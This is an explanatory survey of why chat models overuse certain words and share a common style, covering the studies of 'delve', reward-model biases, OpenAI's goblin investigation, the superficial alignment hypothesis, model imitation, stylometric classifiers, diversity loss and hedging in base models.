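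The reason ChatGPT favours these words is less clear. Pretraining text seemed an unlikely cause, because the 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT's output than in arXiv abstracts, news or Wikipedia. Another theory was that they came from the English of the people who rate answers, many of whom live in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English. However, most varieties had only about a million words of text, and "delve" appeared about once in every two million words in PubMed in 2020, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

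To test whether architecture or algorithms explain the word preferences, researchers compared two versions of Llama 2 that share both, the base model and the chat model. They measured how predictable the original abstracts and ChatGPT's versions were to each model, with lower scores for more predictable text. The base model scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's writing was considerably more predictable to it than the human writing. This points to something in post-training. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than the 21 words, and their sentence structure or stock phrases may account for the chat model's lower score.

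Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the favoured words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The results were also partly due to the materials, since making ChatGPT use "surpasses" in an abstract that doesn't compare anything makes the abstract worse.

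The first study found no evidence that architecture, algorithms or training data cause the overuse, but it did not rule them out. Juzek and Ward had no access to ChatGPT's pretraining corpus or its example answers, and they still suspect that training data and model design play a part.

### Testing whether raters like these words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at preference tuning. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue from the first half. (An instruct model is one that has had post-training.) Each model wrote more than two million words. Some of the largest differences, in occurrences per million words, were:

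| Word | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's entire output, so the exact percentage is unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model stayed on the subject. The overall pattern is much more reliable, since 813 of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model were also significantly more common in the instruct model's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

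Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most plausible cause, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because Llama's instruct version has also had instruction tuning, safety training, and training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to make models overuse words. The prompt may also have mattered. It began with an instruction to continue an academic article, which an instruct model is trained to follow, while a base model treats it as part of the text to continue.

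They therefore tested whether people prefer these words. For each of 50 abstracts, they had the instruct model write 500 versions from the same keywords, then discarded those that were too long or too short, or that contained notorious words such as "delve". They scored each remaining version by how heavily it used words the instruct model favours, and paired the highest-scoring version of each abstract with the lowest. The final experiment used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The 400 raters came from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters in such countries.

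In 4,039 ratings, the raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this preference as significant ($p < 0.01$), but there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

Each pair consisted of the top and bottom versions out of about 170. Two ordinary answers to the same prompt would usually differ much less, so any preference between them would probably be smaller. Both versions in a pair came from the instruct model and may have differed in ways other than vocabulary.

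Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which removed about half of the 8,000 possible ratings. Such exclusions are normal in online experiments, but they make the remaining participants less like the paid raters they stand in for. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If they are right, the exclusions removed the people most likely to show this effect.

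The statistics are also weaker than they look. The significance test treats every rating as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each person rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between people, and it gave the same estimate of 52.4%. But the $z$-score they report for it, 33.2, compares the estimate with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. That score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

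Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Overall, the experiment is weak evidence for a small preference.

### How a small preference can grow

A preference of 52.4% looks far too small to explain a word becoming dozens of times more common. But preference tuning can magnify small differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns reward scores into chances of winning a comparison, a 52.4% chance corresponds to a reward gap of

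$$\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

In the toy corpus, a reward gap of 0.2 raised the odds of "slept" by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. Here the odds of the favoured text against the other one go up by a factor of $e^{0.096/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two texts were equally likely to begin with, the result is:

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds rise | New share of the favoured text |
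|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 99% |

When the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the model reproduces the split in the raters' preferences. A weaker penalty turns a slight preference into a near certainty, even though the ratings are the same.

This illustration shows that a word can become very common in a model's answers without any rater liking it much. It is not an estimate for any real model. It assumes that the reward model learned the raters' preference perfectly, that the words alone caused the preference, and that tuning reached the optimum. It compares two whole texts of about 100 words, so the factors don't apply to any single word.

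### Word preferences that reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on ratings. The reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences, so its scores don't depend only on what the raters preferred. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When they scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

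Christian and colleagues found a similar split across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked achievement words such as "success" and "skills" higher, while those built on Gemma ranked relationship words such as "friends" higher. The probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models gave these words already differed in the same way.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama or Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With 77,000 rated pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that may not always be enough, because reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's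 training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

Since the ratings were the same, the difference must come from the starting models. Their pretraining text may not be the cause, because Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and training procedure. Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models on different corpora to see which word their reward models favour.

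Some evidence suggests a more general carry-over from pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common English words. For a prompt about the best thing ever, all ten models tested showed this bias, but only two did once the analysis accounted for common words often being positive. A bias towards common words can't explain why models favour "delve", which was rare before ChatGPT.

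Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, can also favour wording that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers edited answers to add features such as jargon or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. For both of these features, the reward models disagreed with human judgments more than half the time. Across all the features tested, the features' correlation was +0.36 with the models' preferences and -0.12 with people's. A language model may therefore overuse a word even if no rater liked it.

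### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traced ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem very alarming at the time.

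With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of goblins, and a second investigation found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses. Its instructions told the model to be playful with language, which explained some of the difference. But mentions of goblins seemed to increase with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

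The company then took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined, an effect nobody had intended.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. A model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a change made in one can easily affect the other.

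Reusing the model's answers as training data could then strengthen the habit. Some highly rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and developers often use such answers as instruction-tuning examples, which teach the next model to mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found an unusual number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most references to frogs were legitimate.

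OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

This is better evidence than outside researchers have been able to get for "delve", because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the answers written during training and the later training data. It still falls short of counterfactual retraining, because the account doesn't describe training the same model again without the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't say how much higher the creature answers scored. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell after mid-March because users could no longer select the Nerdy personality, so the fall shows the effect of the personality's instructions,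 not of the reward. The rise in GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, is more informative because it suggests that the habit could persist without the instructions that had first encouraged it.

### Words that arrive with example answers

Instruction tuning may also make a model favour certain words, without any reward. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 language models each got the prompt "Pick a word" up to eight times, with an instruction to reply in one word. They answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models, from more than twenty developers, included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Narrower questions produced more agreement. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of American students in an older survey gave "oak" as their first answer.

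Word frequency doesn't explain these preferences. The models gave 122 different answers to "Pick a word", and "serendipity" is the 113th most common of them in ordinary text. The models' favourite answer was also the one most common in ordinary text for only 14 of Parikh's 96 prompts. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have made up an average of 12% of the answers to a prompt, but it made up 63%.

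To find out when the favourites appear, Parikh tested open models for which the developers had released a version from each stage of training. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, the answers to "Pick a word" were:

| Stage | Share of answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 14% |
| After DPO | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2% |

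Here preference tuning made the favourite word less common. Over all 96 prompts, instruction tuning raised the share of Olmo's answers that matched the 105 models' favourites from 23% to 54%, and the later stages added only a few percentage points. This weakens Juzek and Ward's argument that preference tuning must be responsible for the overuse of "nuanced" because instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse.

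Part of that jump comes from the model learning to answer questions. Parikh compared the probabilities that the Olmo base model gave to a handful of popular answers. The base model already ranked the overall favourite first for 68% of the prompts, and that figure was the same after instruction tuning. Tuning seems to have put more probability on answers that pretraining had made likely.

The training data suggests why Olmo favours "serendipity" but doesn't prove it. The word occurs in only 395 of Olmo's 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples, or about one in 5,400. But in some of those examples, a made-up software tool returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A few examples that closely match a prompt may influence the answer more than the word's overall frequency does. Testing this would require removing those examples and retraining the model. Two smaller open models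 never answered "serendipity" at any stage, so such examples may not affect every model in the same way.

### Verbal tics in the models of 2026

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. They reviewed models from eight developers up to October 2026 and found many complaints but few comparable measurements of the newest releases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a note on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two GPT-6 models, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5.5 addressed complaints about jargon. Some users have since praised the clearer prose, but most of these reports lack the prompts and answers needed to check them.

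Models favour certain words in other languages as well as English. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek compared text by GPT-4.1 with human news writing in 34 languages and found that in 24 of them the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize". If the model had merely copied each language's word frequencies, the same meaning would probably not stand out in so many. One possible explanation is that post-training data is mostly English and the habit carries over in translation.

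The most detailed recent measurements come from *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Chinese readers, like English ones, often regard this phrase as a sign of AI writing. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people did. The phrase is useful when a reader might believe X, so Peng and colleagues also had a language model judge 307 of the models' uses in context, and then audited its judgments. They classed 53% as correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of the human uses, though they had only 33 human examples.

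They found signs of the preference at several stages of training:

- In all five families of open models they examined, the phrase became more common after instruction tuning. In the two families with a separate DPO stage, it became more common again.
- In two public sets of preference data, preferred answers contained the phrase more often than rejected ones, by 15% and 27%.
- Three of five reward models usually gave a higher score to "not X, but Y" than to "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth leaned the same way, and the fifth favoured the reversed order.

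The reward-model comparison is the best controlled of these, because the two versions have the same content and differ only in order. The other evidence is observational, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and does not show which data caused the increase. They propose adding the phrase to preference pairs or removing it, then retraining with everything else fixed.

Tests of the open models also leave much of the habit unexplained. These models used the phrase more as training progressed, but ten of the twelve versions tested still used it less often than people do. The commercial models use it much more, perhaps because they were trained at a larger scale or on data that their developers haven't released.

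## Where the chat style comes from

Besides favourite words, an assistant's answers tend to share a polite tone, a similar length, headings and bulleted lists, and standard ways of hedging or refusing. A base model can write like this because its corpus includes help pages, encyclopedias and patient forum replies. But the corpus also includes exercise lists and sarcastic replies, so a base model given only a question could continue with any of these kinds of text.

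One way to picture this is to treat the base model as a mixture of document types. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a continuation and $s$ a type of document, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

Suppose that before tuning, the model follows some question with a list of further questions 70% of the time, a casual forum reply 25% of the time and an orderly answer 5% of the time. Turning it into an assistant means raising the 5%, and much of that increase can come from changing the first word. If half of all orderly answers in the corpus began with "Certainly", and only one in a thousand other continuations did, then a continuation that starts with "Certainly" would be an orderly answer 96% of the time. After that word, the model can continue much as it would have before tuning.

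A real network contains no such list of types, but *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and the tokens that mark its style. If refusals also depend on their opening words, that would help explain why malicious fine-tuning can undo them so easily.

Lists and headings seem to come mainly from post-training. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced every word in models' outputs with "xxx", leaving only the formatting, and trained a classifier to identify which of four models had written each one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time for instruct models but only 38.5% for their base versions, which mostly write plain text and so have little formatting to tell them apart. The prompts may explain part of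 the gap, since the base models continued web pages while the instruct models answered chat messages.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that tuning selects a style is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name that comes from *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In the mixture above, tuning would then change $P(s \mid x)$ and leave $P(y \mid x, s)$ roughly the same.

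If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the style. The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts with answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. After Meta's LLaMA model was fine-tuned on these alone, people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024). GPT-4, which was the leading model of the time and had far more post-training, won the rest. People who compare two answers notice the style at once but may not check the facts, which weakens this evidence.

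Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers and checked how highly its base model ranked each token. The base model ranked most of the tokens first, and the exceptions were largely stylistic, such as transitions and disclaimers. They also got a base model to answer like an assistant without tuning it, using a method called URIAL that puts instructions and a few example answers in the prompt.

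These comparisons make the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer. At every position, the base model's context includes the tuned model's answer up to that point, including an opening that the base model might never have produced. A few changed tokens can also determine whether an answer refuses a request or fulfills it, so tuning can make an important difference even when the models agree on most tokens.

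The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is also hard to test without a definition of "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers one based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use a pretrained model, and anything it adds, such as a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, counts towards its length. The hypothesis is then that access to the pretrained model makes the shortest program much shorter.

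Estimates for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following support this claim, since programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to do well. The estimates for checkpoints from different stages of training are less favourable to the original hypothesis. Getting strong performance from a model that had only been pretrained often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, whereas after post-training it took less than a kilobyte, about the length of a long paragraph. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 1.75 gigabytes of knowledge, so adding a gigabyte would hardly be superficial.

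### Where more tuning keeps helping

LIMA relied on people's overall judgments. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of several sizes on growing numbers of examples. Scores rose as a power law, so each doubling of the examples brought the same proportional gain. Style and format levelled off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. Post-training could also make a model better at learning new knowledge and using it to answer multi-step questions. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

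Reinforcement learning adds to the case against the hypothesis. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model learned the form of an answer from fine-tuning on examples that taught only that form, and its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. This fits the hypothesis for format but not for post-training as a whole, though the experiments cover only one small model and problems whose answers a program can check.

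It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a correct solution earns one extra point. By the formula for preference tuning, with $\beta$ at 0.1, training would raise its success rate to 69%. On a test that allows one attempt, this would look like a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution. If the base model solved the problem only once in $10^{15}$ attempts, a correct solution would be unlikely to appear during training, so the checking program would have none to reward.

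Training can still reach solutions that the starting model is unlikely to produce, but it does so in stages, as each improvement makes other solutions likely enough to sample. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether training elicits an existing capability or creates a new one. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the starting model may only amplify what that model could already do, while fine-tuning on good enough example answers may teach a model something it would not have produced by itself.

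### Copying a stronger model's answers

In 2023, many developers trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get a similar assistant cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated the models' answers highly, but on tests of factual knowledge and other skills, the models had closed little of the gap to ChatGPT except on tasks that the training data from ChatGPT covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without becoming as accurate.

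The training loss suggests why a smaller model can learn the style of a knowledgeable answer without the knowledge. Training on an answer that gives an obscure date makes the model more likely to write a date in that position, whether or not it has stored the fact. A few thousand such answers are enough to teach the style, but they contain only a tiny part of the knowledge behind it.

Later work has often copied a model's worked reasoning along with its answers, with more success on mathematics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition problems and had another model, Qwen3-32B, write out the solutions. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on them. The results on three mathematics tests depended heavily on how they had asked for the problems:

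| Training problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Requested directly | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Requested in batches, each problem with a confidence score | 34.8% | 45.0% |

The second way of asking produces more varied problems. Copied reasoning can raise accuracy, which contradicts a blanket reading of Gudibande and colleagues, but it can also lower it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can make a model less capable, though its evidence comes mostly from one test of difficult science questions. In none of these experiments did the small model become as knowledgeable as its source, and the gains on mathematics may come partly from better use of methods it had already learned.

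### Telling models apart

Assistants share a general manner, but each also has its own. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It correctly identified which model wrote 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.3% for four open instruct models, and fell only to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text and 93.0% when they were told to use at most 100 words.

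For both chat and instruct models, the first token alone was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" and Claude with phrases such as "based on the text". The models differed even in their use of very common words. Claude used "the" and "and" less often than the others.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained it again on each altered version:

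| Version of the text | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four base models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

A classifier can usually identify which model wrote a text from word choice alone, and it can usually still do so after the text has been paraphrased or translated. Sun and colleagues conclude from the second result that meaning matters more than exact wording, but the two kinds of clue overlap, and success with either one doesn't show which matters more. A paraphrase may also keep the order of the points and the amount of detail, which are matters of style as much as of meaning.

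The classifier could tell the base models apart more easily than one might expect, given how much of the same web text their developers use. Some differences in style therefore exist before post-training. Sampling methods were much harder to identify. When the classifier had to tell which of two methods had produced an answer from the same model, it was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

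Most studies of style don't retrain a model on changed data to see the effect, but two further experiments come close. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and the classifier's accuracy at telling the pair apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma, and the classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the example answers determined most of a model's style, though some difference between the starting models remained.

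Training one model on another's answers can teach it more than how to answer. For example, if developers use a modern assistant's answers to teach a model trained only on old text to chat, the model may pick up the assistant's manner too. Fine-tuning can also pass on traits unrelated to the apparent content of the examples.

A similar style doesn't show which of two models learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. But the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so the result shows only which of them Grok resembled most. In a similar test, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, but ChatGPT can't have learned its style from Phi-4, a Microsoft model that came out after GPT-4o.

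### Similar answers from different models

Small, consistent differences are enough for a classifier to tell two models apart, even when they give nearly the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how often models give such similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. The answers about time formed two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

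To measure similarity, Jiang and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in their descriptions of a phone case. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those usually answer different requests, and two texts about phone cases will be fairly similar whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline. Comparing the models with 50 people answering the same request would show how unusual the models are.

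The causes are also unsettled. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from one another's models. Sun and colleagues' experiment makes training on other models' text a plausible explanation, because fine-tuning two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them hard to tell apart.

Reward models may also contribute to the chat style. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with reward models' scores. The scores matched the average ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning will favour that answer even though people, on average, don't prefer it.

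### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose that the ratings themselves reduce variety. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. The proposal treats an answer's reward as the sum of its real usefulness and a bonus for being typical, measured by the probability that the base model gives it:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

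Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias towards typical text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent $\gamma$ matters. An exponent above 1 has the same effect as a lower temperature, so $\gamma = 2$ matches a temperature of 0.5. The user's temperature setting applies on top of this.

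*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings, matched so that both answers in a pair were equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. But the pairs were matched only on correctness, so the more typical answers may also have been clearer, and part of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

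The effect shrinks as answers get longer, because the estimates use the average log probability per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers that are all $T$ tokens long, the estimates imply an exponent of $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer, about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token story. The measured bias could make a model name the same US state nearly every time, but it seems too weak to explain much sameness in longer texts unless $\beta$ is very small.

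Models lose variety during post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage, a diversity score based on embeddings fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Some of the loss came before DPO, during instruction tuning, and ratings can't explain that part because instruction tuning doesn't use them.

Prompting can often recover the variety that a model's answers lose in tuning. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. It brought the Tulu model's diversity after DPO back up to about 15% and made other models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When GPT-4.1 listed US states this way, the probabilities it gave were much closer to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus than the frequencies of its answers to repeated requests for a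 single state. These results are some of the better support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because they suggest that tuning changed which answer came first without erasing the alternatives.

Raising the temperature doesn't always restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when all the options should have been equally likely, tuned models chose the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the top option's score was more than 14 units above the next one's, which means odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can also be more varied than the human text they should match.

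### When a model writes "I don't know"

Hedging is the most important part of the chat style to get right, because readers use it to decide what to believe. Pretraining teaches a model to write "I don't know" where a human author would have written it, but the author's gaps in knowledge have no particular connection with the model's. A corpus also contains few admissions of ignorance, because people seldom write articles about subjects they know nothing about.

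In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined this in a model with no post-training. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholarship from antiquity to the early 20th century. The corpus included histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist scriptures, medical texts and poems, and they removed all English letters and Arabic numerals from it. Classical Chinese has many set phrases for professing ignorance, so the model had plenty of ways to hedge.

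The first test was whether the model distinguishes real history from invented history. Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about plausible events that never happened, and 92 in which a real person does something impossible. In one of the impossible prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. For each prompt, they measured the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

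Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for impossible deeds attributed to real people. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of factual knowledge, since no full prompt about a real event appeared in the corpus more than once. But parts of those prompts were more common. The phrase "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", about a Han dynasty general, appeared 40 times, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appeared. Perplexity may have been lower for real events because the corpus contained more of their phrasing, which would not require the model to know what happened.

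The model expressed uncertainty less often when asked about matters outside its training corpus. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 answers to each question and found phrases of uncertainty in 8.3% of answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of answers to questions about matters outside the corpus. Ministers in the histories often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give detailed advice, so the phrase goes with familiar kinds of question. The model answered unfamiliar questions with fluent invention. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, for example, it answered that a cat could, then wrote about filial piety.

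Chen and colleagues then ran similar tests on seven older base models, four in English and three in Japanese:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on invented events relative to real ones | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small (English) | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
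| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small (Japanese) | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Invented history was harder to predict for six of the eight models, and the two exceptions were small Japanese models. None of the eight hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models were trained on Wikipedia and web text and hardly hedged at all. Chen and colleagues point out that encyclopedias rarely contain hedging. They conclude that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often a model hedges, and that a model needs explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, before its "I don't know" reflects what it knows.

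The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. The corpora differ in language, subject and size, and the models differ too, so no comparison isolates the effect of hedging conventions. A more direct test would be to remove the ministers' formula from the Classical Chinese corpus and train the model again. The reversed pattern in the Classical Chinese model is also uncertain, because its $p$-value of 0.023 comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run, which are not independent. Chen and colleagues call that result suggestive.

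The evidence that base models never learn to hedge appropriately is also weak. The English test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions and the Japanese test only five of each, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, hedged more on unfamiliar questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting set phrases also misses any doubt that a model expresses in other words. Chen and colleagues think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they tested none above 1.56 billion parameters. Recent base models are far larger, and some, like Olmo 3, have also trained on example instructions.

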